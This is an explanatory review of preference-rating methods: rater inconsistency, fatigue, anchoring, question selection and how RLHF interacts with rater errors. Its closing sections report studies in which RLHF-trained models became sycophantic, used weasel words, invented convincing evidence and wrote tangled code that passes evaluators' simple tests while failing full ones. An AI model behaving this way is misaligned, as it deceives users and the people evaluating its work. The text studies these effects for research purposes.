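Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, describes the standard one, which the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith devised. For an odd number of items, n, at most (n³ − n)/24 triples can be cycles. With five items that is 120/24, or 5 of the 10 triples. Kendall's coefficient of consistence is

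1 − (number of cyclic triples / largest possible number),

so it is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for the most cyclic answers possible.

Counting wins is quicker than inspecting triples. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one answer beats the other two, and an answer with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triples. Suppose the five answers win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. Then 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 of the 10 triples have no cycle, which leaves 2 cycles and a coefficient of 0.6. If every answer wins twice, there are 5 cycles and the coefficient is 0.

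A rater who flips a coin for every comparison averages 2.5 cycles on five items, for a coefficient of 0.5, but produces no cycles about 12% of the time. One set of five without cycles therefore cannot rule out coin-flipping. Three separate sets take 30 comparisons, and a coin-flipper completes all three without a cycle only about once in 600 attempts. R Documentation's *circular {eba}*, the manual for a program that counts cycles, warns that the usual significance test may be wrong below eight items, so small sets need exact counts or simulation.

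Cycles can also come from a rater who has a consistent ranking but makes ordinary mistakes. If three answers are one point apart and the rater chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, about 13% of triples are cycles. The number of cycles is also a poor guide to the number of mistakes. In a ranking of five items, reversing one comparison between neighbours creates no cycles, while reversing the comparison between the top and bottom items creates three. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give a more extreme example with 102 items, where a single reversal produces one cycle in one case and 100 in another.

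The formula stops working when raters can answer "equal". With four items, the largest number of inconsistent triples rises from 2 to 4, because Kułakowski also counts triples such as A+ better than A, but both equal to B. A rater torn between accuracy and warmth produces this pattern if "equal" is the only way to avoid choosing. The extended index would mark such a rater as inconsistent, even though the rater simply finds B incomparable to both A and A+.

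Taken together, the checks give different kinds of raters quite different profiles. The figures assume that the developer puts the answers on random sides the first time:

| Rater | Repeats that agree, same layout | Repeats that agree, swapped | Triples that are cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Has a ranking with gaps of one point, chooses by Bradley–Terry | 67% | 67% | 13% |
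| Always picks the shorter answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The rater with the best scores never needs to read the answers.

### Consistent people, cyclic majorities

Developers often have only one answer per rater for each pair, but looking for cycles in the pooled votes can mislead them. Pooling can create a cycle that no rater has, as it did with the descriptions of Paris. This can happen with just three raters. If they rank the salt answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each rater is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox. Pooling can also hide cycles. If two raters have the same cycle in opposite directions, their votes cancel out and the pooled votes show three ties.

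The majority of one person's answers can be misleading too. Regenwetter and colleagues describe an academic who teaches in three buildings in turn. She lets a student choose two possible meeting places and always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching that day. Over many weeks, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Yet on any given day she clearly ranks the three places by distance. A rater who cares most about accuracy in one session and about warmth in the next could look irrational for the same reason.

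There is a limit to what changing rankings can explain. If someone ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, both must hold at once at least 80% of the time, and then A is also above C. In general,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The academic's figures come to exactly 1, so she just passes. Figures of 90%, 90% and 70% come to 1.1, so a person with those figures fails, even though their majority choice in each pair fits the ranking A first, B second and C third.

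### How rare cyclic preferences are

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) provides the classic evidence that individuals really have cyclic preferences. Tversky built five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5 to $4. He expected some people to choose the bigger prize when the odds were close, but the better odds when the difference was large. He screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed to choose this way, and asked them about each of the ten pairs 20 times, mixing in other gambles so that they would not remember their answers.

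One student preferred each gamble to the next one down the list at least 75% of the time, but preferred the first to the last only 15% of the time. Six of the eight students had majority choices that formed cycles, and the result was significant for five of them by Tversky's test. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

The students' rule resembles a sensible rating guideline: choose the more accurate answer, or the warmer one if they are about equally accurate. Suppose three answers score 2, 3 and 4 for accuracy and 6, 4 and 2 for warmth, and the rater treats a one-point gap in accuracy as "about equal". The rater will prefer the first answer to the second because it is warmer, the second to the third for the same reason, and the third to the first because it is more accurate. A careful rater who follows the guideline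 will produce this cycle every time. The rater can avoid the cycle by first sorting answers into fixed accuracy classes and comparing warmth only within a class.

Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed the data to test whether a person who always has some ranking, but not always the same one, could have made these choices. Six of the eight students had choice rates outside the limit above, but only one by more than chance would explain. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 people they had not screened and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 sets of choices violated the limit significantly, both from the same person. Four of 107 sets of pooled data from other studies also violated it significantly.

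This is good evidence that cyclic preferences are hard to demonstrate, but weaker evidence that people have rankings. Someone who flips a coin every time also passes the test, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. In the new experiment, one participant's choices in one set contained 55 cyclic triples out of 200, and coin-flipping would give about 50. The test still found no significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues also note that people with no clear preference are especially likely to produce cycles by accident when they have to choose.

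Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questions the assumption that people draw a fresh ranking for every choice. If a ranking lasts for a while, overall choice rates omit useful information, and asking about all three pairs in one sitting would be better. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of the gambling task and find many people with predictable majority cycles, while *Risky decision making* reports that recent attempts did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. Majority cycles alone don't show that a person's preferences are intransitive, as the example of the academic's meetings shows. When a rater of text produces a cycle, ordinary mistakes and shifting priorities are more likely explanations, unless the same rater repeats the cycle in the same direction.

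### Steady answers without a ranking

A fixed rule for settling hard cases can hide incomparability, as with the rater who always sides with accuracy. A rater who picks the shorter answer whenever torn will also choose the same answer on every repeat, even with the sides swapped or the question reworded, and so will pass all the earlier checks.

Counting cycles may not help either. If A+ is about as short as A, the rater picks A+ over A because it is more accurate, and picks both over B because they are shorter, so the choices look like a perfect ranking. But if the correction comes with an explanation, A might have 60 words, B 70 and A+ 80. The rater then picks A over B and B over A+ because each is shorter, but still picks A+ over A because it is better. These choices form a cycle that recurs on every repeat, which random mistakes would not produce.

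A developer can set this trap deliberately by choosing a third answer whose length falls between those of the original and the improved version. The trap catches only habits the developer has thought of. A rater who settles hard cases by the number of bullet points would not be caught, so it is also worth asking raters why they chose as they did on a few of the pairs they answer most consistently.

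## Fatigue and shifting standards over a series of questions

Many raters judge differently at the end of the day than at the start, unlike a rater who always picks the shorter answer. They get tired or bored, but they also get better at the task and work out what they care about. If someone prefers A to B at nine o'clock and B to A at noon, the developer needs to know whether the rater has tired, in which case the early answers deserve more trust, or has learned something, in which case the later ones do.

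### Four kinds of change

In Xing's formula, the log odds of a choice are a default tendency plus the attention multiplier times the true difference. Either the default tendency or the multiplier can change as the questions go on. If two answers have a true difference of 2, a rater with no default tendency and a multiplier of 1 picks the better one 88% of the time. If the rater's attention later falls and the multiplier drops to 0.5, that rate falls to 73%, and it approaches 50% as the multiplier nears zero.

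The rater might instead get into the habit of clicking the left answer. If the habit adds 0.5 to the log odds of the left answer, the rater picks the better answer 92% of the time when it is on the left and 82% when it is on the right. The average is still 87%, so a developer who tracks only the overall success rate would miss the change.

Falling attention can also make a constant habit look as if it were growing. If the multiplier drops from 1 to 0.25 while the pull to the left stays at 0.5, the better answer wins 73% of the time on the left and 50% on the right. The gap between the sides has grown from 11 percentage points to 23. Half the difference in log odds is 0.5 in both cases, so it is a safer measure of the habit.

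A rater who scores answers one at a time may also become stricter or more lenient. If they start scoring every answer a point lower partway through, they would still rank the answers in the same order, but an answer they saw late gets a lower score than an equally good one they saw early. Comparisons avoid this problem because the rater judges both answers by the same standard.

Finally, the rater's criteria may change. In an earlier example, a rater gave answer A 8 for accuracy and 3 for warmth, and answer B 4 for accuracy and 7 for warmth. If the weight on accuracy falls from 60% to 40% during the session, A goes from leading B by 0.8 to trailing by 0.8. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rater chooses A 69% of the time at first and 31% at the end. A fit to the whole session would score the two answers about equally, although the rater favored one or the other for most of it.

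For a rater who starts with a mild preference for A over B, the four changes leave different traces:

| Change in the rater | A+ against A | A against B | Score for a repeated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention falls | Moves towards 50–50 | Moves towards 50–50 | Varies more |
| Defaults grow | Left answer wins more often | Left answer wins more often | Nearer the rater's usual score |
| Scale drifts | No change | No change | Moves the same way for all answers |
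| Criteria change | Little change | Can reverse | Rises for some answers, falls for others |

Several of these changes can happen at once, and real data rarely contain all the repeats needed to tell them apart.

### A labelling job that got worse

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied three students, all native speakers of Setswana, who labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. These are not preference data, but the researchers recorded the time of every label, so changes in the work can be tracked. After a training round, the students labelled seven batches of about 500 tweets. Their agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would give.

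The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training round to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, although the increase was clear for only two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

The runs are weaker evidence than they look. If someone labels tweets independently of each other, the average run is about

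1 / (1 − s),

where s is the chance that two randomly chosen labels match. In the final dataset, about 43% of tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, so s is 0.38 and chance alone gives runs of about 1.6. A student who came to label 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average 1.85 while reading every one of them. Longer runs could therefore come from a change in criteria, such as a stricter idea of what counts as negative.

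The kind of disagreement could help distinguish fatigue from shifting criteria. Careless clicking should spread disagreements over all the labels, while a shifting boundary should concentrate them on one pair. Most disagreements were between negative and neutral, and according to the results section, these became more common in the later batches. The discussion, however, attributes the decline to more confusion across all pairs of labels. If the results section is right, the pattern suggests shifting criteria at least as much as fatigue.

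Labeling speed was a poor predictor of disagreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but most of that drop came early, while agreement was still high. The students spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. When all three did so within a minute, agreement was 98, and when they were more than a day apart it was 65. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that everyone finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. But the students worked at roughly the same pace in the early batches and spread out in the later ones, when they also had exams and deadlines, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from that of other changes. Students labelling at the same time may also have conferred,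 which could explain their near-perfect agreement, although the software did not show them each other's labels. A shared window may therefore increase agreement without improving accuracy.

### Raters under strain

Most accounts of fatigue predict noisier answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain could also push answers in one direction. They suggest that raters who spend a long time with distressing material may come to prefer replies that immediately comfort and validate the user. Such a rater could still be attentive and consistent but would choose the warm answer B more often than before.

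They use simple arithmetic to argue that this would matter. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing B by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favor of B. The fitted score gap grows by 0.12, and with a training β of 0.1 the ideal solution would multiply the odds of B by about 3.3. More labels would not remove the shift, because it is part of the average.

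Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also shift their standards together, which would make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. That correlation is also illustrative, since nobody has measured it for raters of language models.

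The paper includes no measurements of raters. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it acknowledges that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. Of its five predictions, the one that most directly concerns raters is that their preference for validating replies grows with exposure, but testing this requires data that only the companies hold. The planned pilot would measure the emotional style of three versions of a public language model on 200 prompts. This could show whether the measures work, but not whether tired or distressed raters caused any difference between the versions.

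A developer with timestamps could run a better test. If the order of prompts is random, some raters will judge a given pair just after several prompts about self-harm or abuse, and others after several requests for recipes. If the first group chose the comforting answer more often, that would be evidence for the hypothesis, at least for effects that appear within a session.

### Surveys in which practice offset fatigue

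Transport planners have studied long series of choices for decades, because their surveys ask people to choose repeatedly between imaginary trips that differ in time and cost. Many keep these surveys short because of a 1994 study by Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly, in which people made up to 16 choices and their answers grew significantly noisier. In *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012), Daly and two co-authors tested whether this result holds more generally.

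The researchers used five surveys from the United States, Britain, Denmark and Australia, in which each person made 8 to 16 choices. Everyone got the questions in a random order, so the late questions were no harder on average than the early ones. The researchers estimated a "scale" for each position in the series, with the first question set to 1. This scale plays the same role as the attention multiplier.

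None of the surveys showed a steady decline. In one sample of 1,110 people choosing between toll lanes and ordinary lanes in Atlanta, the scale rose to 1.23 by the eighth question. This means that people who would have chosen an option 73% of the time at the start would choose it 77% of the time by then. In another Atlanta sample the scale stayed flat. Among commuters in Sydney it reached 1.34 by the sixteenth question, although that rise was not quite statistically significant.

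The habit of picking the first option also generally weakened. Danish non-commuters chose the option on the left so often in their first question that travel time had no detectable effect on their choices, but the habit weakened quickly from the second question on. People may simplify the first question because they don't yet know how to answer it. If so, defaulting to one option can be a sign of inexperience as well as fatigue.

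People's priorities also changed in some surveys. In a survey about rail travel, 397 people made 15 choices involving trade-offs between time, cost and safety, and they became more sensitive to all three, by different amounts. Hess and colleagues think people may have been discovering their real trade-offs. They also point out that concentrating on fewer attributes over time could mean either learning or fatigue. Someone who stops comparing everything and just picks the cheaper trip becomes very predictable, so the scale rises. A rising scale is therefore good evidence that people have not started to click at random, but weaker evidence that they are judging well.

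Three other studies in their review found that people's choices became more consistent over the first six, nine or ten questions, and two of those found fatigue after that. An experiment with 96 questions also found that consistency rose and then fell. In another study, answers got worse over the series for people who took the survey online but not for those who took it by mail. This is a concern for developers because their raters mostly work online.

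Sixteen choices are also very few for a paid rater. At the pace people compared news summaries in the study of six interfaces, 16 comparisons would take about 11 minutes. A trip is also easier to take in than two long answers because it consists of a few numbers. These surveys show that a rater's first dozen answers are not necessarily the best, but they do not show how the same rater does after three hours.

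The 1994 study's design may explain why its result was different. Each person answered questions about only nine options until their full ranking could be worked out, so the same options kept coming back. Hess and colleagues suggest that this repetition may have bored people. Repeating many questions to check a rater's consistency could therefore cause some of the inconsistency observed.

### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

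Raters can become more consistent as they learn, even though their starting point remains arbitrary. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they had a firm ranking of the two products but hardly any idea what either was worth.

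The effect persisted with experience in a second experiment, in which 132 people listened to an unpleasant sound for 30 seconds. Some then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, everyone named the payment they would need to hear the sound for different lengths of time. People first asked about 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40 cents. Both groups asked for more when the sound was longer, and the gap between them did not close significantly over the nine rounds.

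The order of the questions can also set the starting point. In a third experiment, some of the 90 students priced a 100-second sound before a 300-second one, and others priced a 600-second sound first. For the same 300 seconds, the first group asked for $5.56 and the second for $3.65. Similarly, a rater who starts with a few terrible answers might give a mediocre one a 5, while a rater who starts with excellent answers might give it a 3, and each may then use their own scale quite consistently.

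The first anchor also mattered more than the latest one. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different sounds. After each one, they answered a question that mentioned a price and then named the payment they would need to hear the sound again. The prices were 10, 50 and then 90 cents for half of the students, and the reverse for the other half. When they named their third payment, all the students had seen all three prices, but those who had started at 10 cents still asked for less (45 cents compared with 63).

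When people bid against each other in small groups, bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started from different anchors did not converge. Developers often hold calibration meetings in which raters discuss examples until they agree. The experiment suggests that such a group could settle on a standard that depends heavily on whichever example came first, and that high agreement afterwards would not reveal this.

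The participants were mostly students at one university, and an unpleasant noise has no market price they could have used as a guide. Hess and colleagues also describe a 2008 study by Bateman and others in which people repeatedly valued unfamiliar goods and the effect of anchors disappeared completely. So practice sometimes removes the effect of an arbitrary starting point, but the two findings don't show when.

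The anchors changed prices but not ranks, which may be the more useful result for raters. When the students in the third experiment ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, neither the anchor nor the order of the sounds made a detectable difference. This favours comparisons over ratings when standards are likely to drift. But Ariely and colleagues argue that people remember earlier decisions and try to stay consistent with them. A rater who happened to choose accuracy over warmth in the first hard case may keep doing so, and the later choices would then look like a preference the rater had from the start.

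### Loops that question one person

Fatigue matters more when a system depends on one person, because nobody else's answers can make up for theirs. In interactive evolutionary computation, a program generates a set of designs, a person judges them, and the program combines the ones the person likes into a new set. With 20 designs in each of 20 rounds, the person makes 400 judgements. At the speeds per item that people reached when comparing pairs in Ou and colleagues' six-interface study, this would take about 23 minutes for photographs and more than two hours for news summaries.

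Bayesian optimisation chooses its questions more carefully, but each comparison still gives little information when a design has many controls. With six controls and ten settings for each, there are a million designs and about 500 billion pairs. Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues (2020), in *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, therefore get more information from each question. The system fixes most of the controls, and the person moves the others along a line until the result looks best. In their example, an expert rotates a molecule to the position where it is most likely to bind to a surface. Each answer implies that the person prefers the chosen position to every other position on the line, so they have far fewer questions to answer.

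However, each question may be harder. Mikkola and colleagues note that the burden grows with the number of controls that move together, and that the question a perfect judge could answer most informatively is not always the best one to ask a person next. If people find it hard to judge several controls at once, a system could vary them one at a time, though this would take more rounds.

Mikkola and colleagues also discuss the case where a person has no preference about a control, so completeness fails, and the person gives an arbitrary answer instead of saying "I do not know". They argue that their statistical model copes with this because its estimate for that control stays uncertain. This is true if the arbitrary answers vary. But a tired person may just leave the slider where it started, and if it always starts in the middle, the estimate will narrow around the middle as if the person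 preferred it. Starting the slider at a random position would expose the habit. Mikkola and colleagues leave an "I do not know" option, and a way of avoiding questions that produce inconsistent answers, to future research.

Even a well-designed feedback loop may never reach a stable result. In *The Human in the Infinite Loop*, Ou, Buschek and colleagues (2022) built a system that reduces the number of faces in a 3D model while keeping its appearance as close to the original as possible. An artist rates several versions, and the system uses the ratings to propose new ones. Two professional artists used it in their daily work for three months, and the loop often failed to reach a result that satisfied them. After a further laboratory study with 20 people, the researchers gave two explanations: the optimiser had no way to deal with contradictory judgements, and its proposals influenced what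 people chose next.

People may also change their goal partway through, but the optimiser assumes a fixed goal. An artist might begin by wanting the fewest possible mesh faces and then discover that this ruins a figure's hands. From then on they reject versions they would have accepted an hour earlier. The optimiser treats the conflict as noise and asks more questions, although the later answers are clear. Giving recent answers more weight would help in this case, but it would make things worse if the artist were just tired.

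Experts may need more rounds of optimisation than novices. Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023), in *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, studied 60 people who optimised texts, photographs and 3D models. Novices could match the experts' results, but people with more expertise went through more rounds, expressed clearer preferences and remained less satisfied. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of an optimiser's performance unless the people using it are similar. Whether someone presses a button marked "I'm satisfied" also depends on their standards as well as the quality of the result.

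### Planning a session

The evidence doesn't support a single limit on session length for every task, so a developer has to find the limit for a given task in a pilot. The simplest method is to scatter easy pairs, such as A+ and A, throughout a long session and see when people start to get them wrong. If 50 raters each judge ten easy pairs in each half of the session, the margin of error is about 3 points, so a fall from 95% to 90% correct is detectable. For one rater with the same 20 pairs, the margin is about 23 points, so the method can help set a common session length but can't establish whether a particular person is tired.

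Each rater should get the questions in their own random order. Otherwise the late questions may be harder, and the effect of difficulty can't be separated from fatigue. Comparing each rater's late answers with their own earlier ones also helps, because people who tire easily may leave, which can make the group's late answers look better than if everyone had stayed.

Random order lets a developer detect that raters have changed, but not whether they have tired or learned. Breaks can help distinguish the two, particularly if the developer gives them at random times. A tired rater should do better on easy pairs after a break. A rater who has changed their mind about how much warmth matters should still hold the new view after a break, and their choices should have changed mostly in pairs where accuracy and warmth conflict.

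Software could also send questions to whoever is least tired. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, tested a system that accounts for raters' mood and fatigue, and it reduced labelling errors. But the raters were simulated, with an assumed fatigue penalty of 2% or 4%, so the result is weak evidence of how much such a system would help with real raters.

Raters often haven't learned the task when they give their first few answers, so a short practice round is useful, and the developer can leave its answers out of the data. But the practice examples also set the standard for raters' later judgments. They should cover the full range of quality, and different raters should see them in different orders, so that whichever example happens to come first doesn't affect the whole dataset.

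A developer can check whether a rater's scale is drifting by having them score the same few anchor items at intervals. If a rater scores three answers 2, 4 and 6 in the morning and 3, 5 and 7 in the afternoon, the scale has moved up by a point, and the developer can subtract a point from the other afternoon scores. Afternoon scores of 3, 4 and 5 would mean the rater now uses less of the scale. If the order of the three has changed, the rater's criteria may have shifted, and adjusting the scale won't correct the scores. Because raters may remember an anchor and repeat their old score, it's safer to use several sets of similar quality and vary which set comes first.

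Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest an alert when the average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8. That threshold should not be used for comparisons. When the answers are randomly assigned to sides, a careful rater picks the left one half the time, and the average run is 2. A rater who has drifted to picking the left answer 70% of the time averages about 2.4, so a sensible threshold would lie between 2 and 2.4 and apply only after a few hundred answers.

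Optimisation loops need a different check, because the system chooses the questions and can't put them in random order. As the loop approaches a good design, the options become more alike, so choices move towards 50–50 even if the person is still paying attention. Inserting a few fixed, easy pairs at random rounds shows whether attention has fallen.

A loop also needs a stopping rule that doesn't depend only on the person's satisfaction. The system could bring back an earlier favourite every few rounds and ask the person to compare it with the current one. If they keep choosing the current favourite, the loop is still making progress. If they prefer the old one, either the loop has led to worse designs or their goal has changed, and the system should ask which. If their choice changes each time they see the same pair, more questions are unlikely to help, so they can rest or take either design.

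## What repeated optimisation does to the options and the raters' errors

Both the raters and the answers they compare change over time. A developer trains a system on one batch of ratings, samples new answers from it, sends those to raters and trains again. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected ratings for its chat models in weekly batches, always on answers from the latest versions, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on kinds of answers it has not seen. In later rounds, both answers in a pair are usually decent, and earlier raters' choices have shaped both.

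### Better options are harder to compare

Imagine a model whose answers come in four grades of quality, 0 to 3, all equally common. Training follows the ideal solution described earlier, with β at 1 and the grade as the reward, and the second round starts from the model that the first one produced:

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with the top grade | 25% | 64% | 86% |
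| Pairs with the same grade | 25% | 48% | 76% |
| Average gap between two answers | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The gaps shrink here because the scale has a maximum. They may not shrink if training keeps producing better kinds of answers, and a developer can widen them by pairing answers from different models. For Llama 2, Meta took the two answers in each pair from different versions of the model and varied how randomly each was generated.

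The effect can be stronger in a loop with one person. Near the best setting of a smooth control, such as the brightness of a photograph, quality usually falls with the square of the distance from the best. Halving all the distances therefore cuts the differences in value to a quarter. Attention may fall too, because people look less closely when both options seem fine. Suppose the true difference drops from 1 to 0.25 and the attention multiplier from 1 to 0.5. By Xing's bound, the minimum number of labels needed to tell which option is better, with a 5% chance of error, then rises from 4 (3.24 before rounding up) to

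4 × 0.9² / (0.5² × 0.25²) = 207.36, or 208 labels.

The smaller difference multiplies the minimum by 16 and the lower attention by 4. A simple majority vote would need about 690 labels.

Reward models also do worse on close pairs. Meta's raters said how much better their chosen answer was, and Meta then checked how often its reward models picked the same answer:

| Rater's verdict | Safety model, safety pairs | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs |
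|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

Guessing would score 50%. The raters also agreed with each other less on similar answers, so some of the errors come from noise that no model could predict. Meta argued that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model. That is reasonable early in training, but less so once clear differences are rare.

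Newer models also make more errors when the options are close in quality. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) tested reward models for speech quality on pairs of recordings that listeners had scored. Even the best model ranked at least 40% of the pairs with the closest scores wrongly, and errors fell sharply as the gap widened. For open-ended questions to language models, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality. The paper hypothesises that this happens because developers train these models mostly on answers that differ clearly.

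### Selecting the most uncertain pairs

As the options improve, systems that ask about the pair whose result is hardest to predict increasingly pick near-ties.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to learn how fast its owner would like it to move. If any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, the question that splits the possibilities in half is whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A perfect judge could answer it, but a person can't see the difference. The researchers also studied volume removal, a popular method that selects questions to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible with each answer. They proved that a question with two identical options scores at least as high as any other by the method's own measure. The method works in practice because the search usually settles on some other question.

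Their alternative selects the question with the highest expected information gain:

information gain = the system's uncertainty about the answer − the rater's own uncertainty.

For example, the system might predict a 50–50 result for each of two pairs, so its uncertainty is 1 bit for each. In the first pair, the options are nearly equal and the rater would choose at random, so the rater's uncertainty is also 1 bit and the gain is zero. In the second, half of the candidate reward functions imply that the rater will choose A 95% of the time, and the other half imply the same for B. The rater's uncertainty is 0.29 bits, and the gain is 0.71 bits.

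Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people who judged a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and 12 who judged a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. *Beyond Labels* (2026) uses a similar rule, which avoids items where most of the uncertainty comes from human noise.

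Choosing pairs by information gain works only if the system can predict which pairs people find hard. Suppose the salt answers A and C differ greatly in quality because C gives dangerous advice, but raters rarely notice the danger. A system that assumes raters pay normal attention will predict a clear preference and select the pair, but the raters will split evenly. After enough of these ratings, the system will estimate that A and C are about equally good and stop selecting the pair. It therefore wastes less money on this pair than a simpler rule would, but its estimate is still wrong.

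*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) cites a 2010 study by Du and Ling as evidence that people make more errors on items a model is unsure about, and it builds this into its method. But selecting uncertain pairs may do only modest harm. When *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's recorded human preferences, this approach lagged behind the paper's own method at first but nearly caught up.

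Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that a more elaborate selection method won barely more comparisons than random choice, although each cycle took about 20 times as long. They used AI judges and picked the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward, so the result is little evidence about near-ties or human raters. It does make random selection a sensible default, at least for the small models they tested (up to seven billion parameters).

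### How small differences expose raters' habits

Shrinking differences also give more influence to whatever sways raters regardless of merit. As the options converge, the true difference counts for less in Xing's formula, but the default tendency need not shrink. Suppose the worse answer sounds more confident, which adds 0.5 to its log odds, and the attention multiplier is 1:

| True lead of the better answer | Raters who choose it |
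|---|---|
| 2 | 82% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 44% |

The same raters, with the same weakness for confidence, start by mostly choosing correctly and end by mostly choosing wrongly.

Training then magnifies the habit. If raters choose an answer that wrongly agrees with the user 55% of the time, its fitted reward is only 0.2 higher than the alternative's. With a β of 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of such answers by about 7.4. A model that gave them 30% of the time would give them 76% of the time after training.

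Researchers call this tendency to agree sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) lists evidence of it in political questions, medical settings and theorem proving, and cites earlier findings that some forms grow stronger after RLHF. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can fix the problem, because raters still use agreement as a cue when they reduce a complex judgement to one click. That seems too strong, because a rater who knows the correct answer can reject the agreeable one, and enough of these choices would weaken the link between agreement and preference. But more choices from raters who don't know the answer won't help.

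Training can also teach a model to be vague or misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

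### Wen and colleagues' experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

For the reading task, the researchers trained the model against two reward models, one built from people's judgements of such arguments and one from general votes on Arena. For programming, they rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

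They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with experience in Python. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know which outputs came from the trained model. Training barely improved correctness, but it had these effects on the evaluators:

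| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first setting, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that failed many of the full tests but passed the ones evaluators devised. Evaluators put in no less effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540.

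Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) cast doubt on the size of these effects in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The language model received only a short opening excerpt during training, which did not contain enough to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. For those questions, neither model had the text needed to identify the correct answer, so training could reward only arguments that sounded right.

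Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model, full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they cut the passages again while keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. This suggests the missing text was the main reason the original model did not improve. They did not rerun the human study or the other two settings, but they found that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. According to the critique, the original researchers consider the limited information part of the design, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole passage either.

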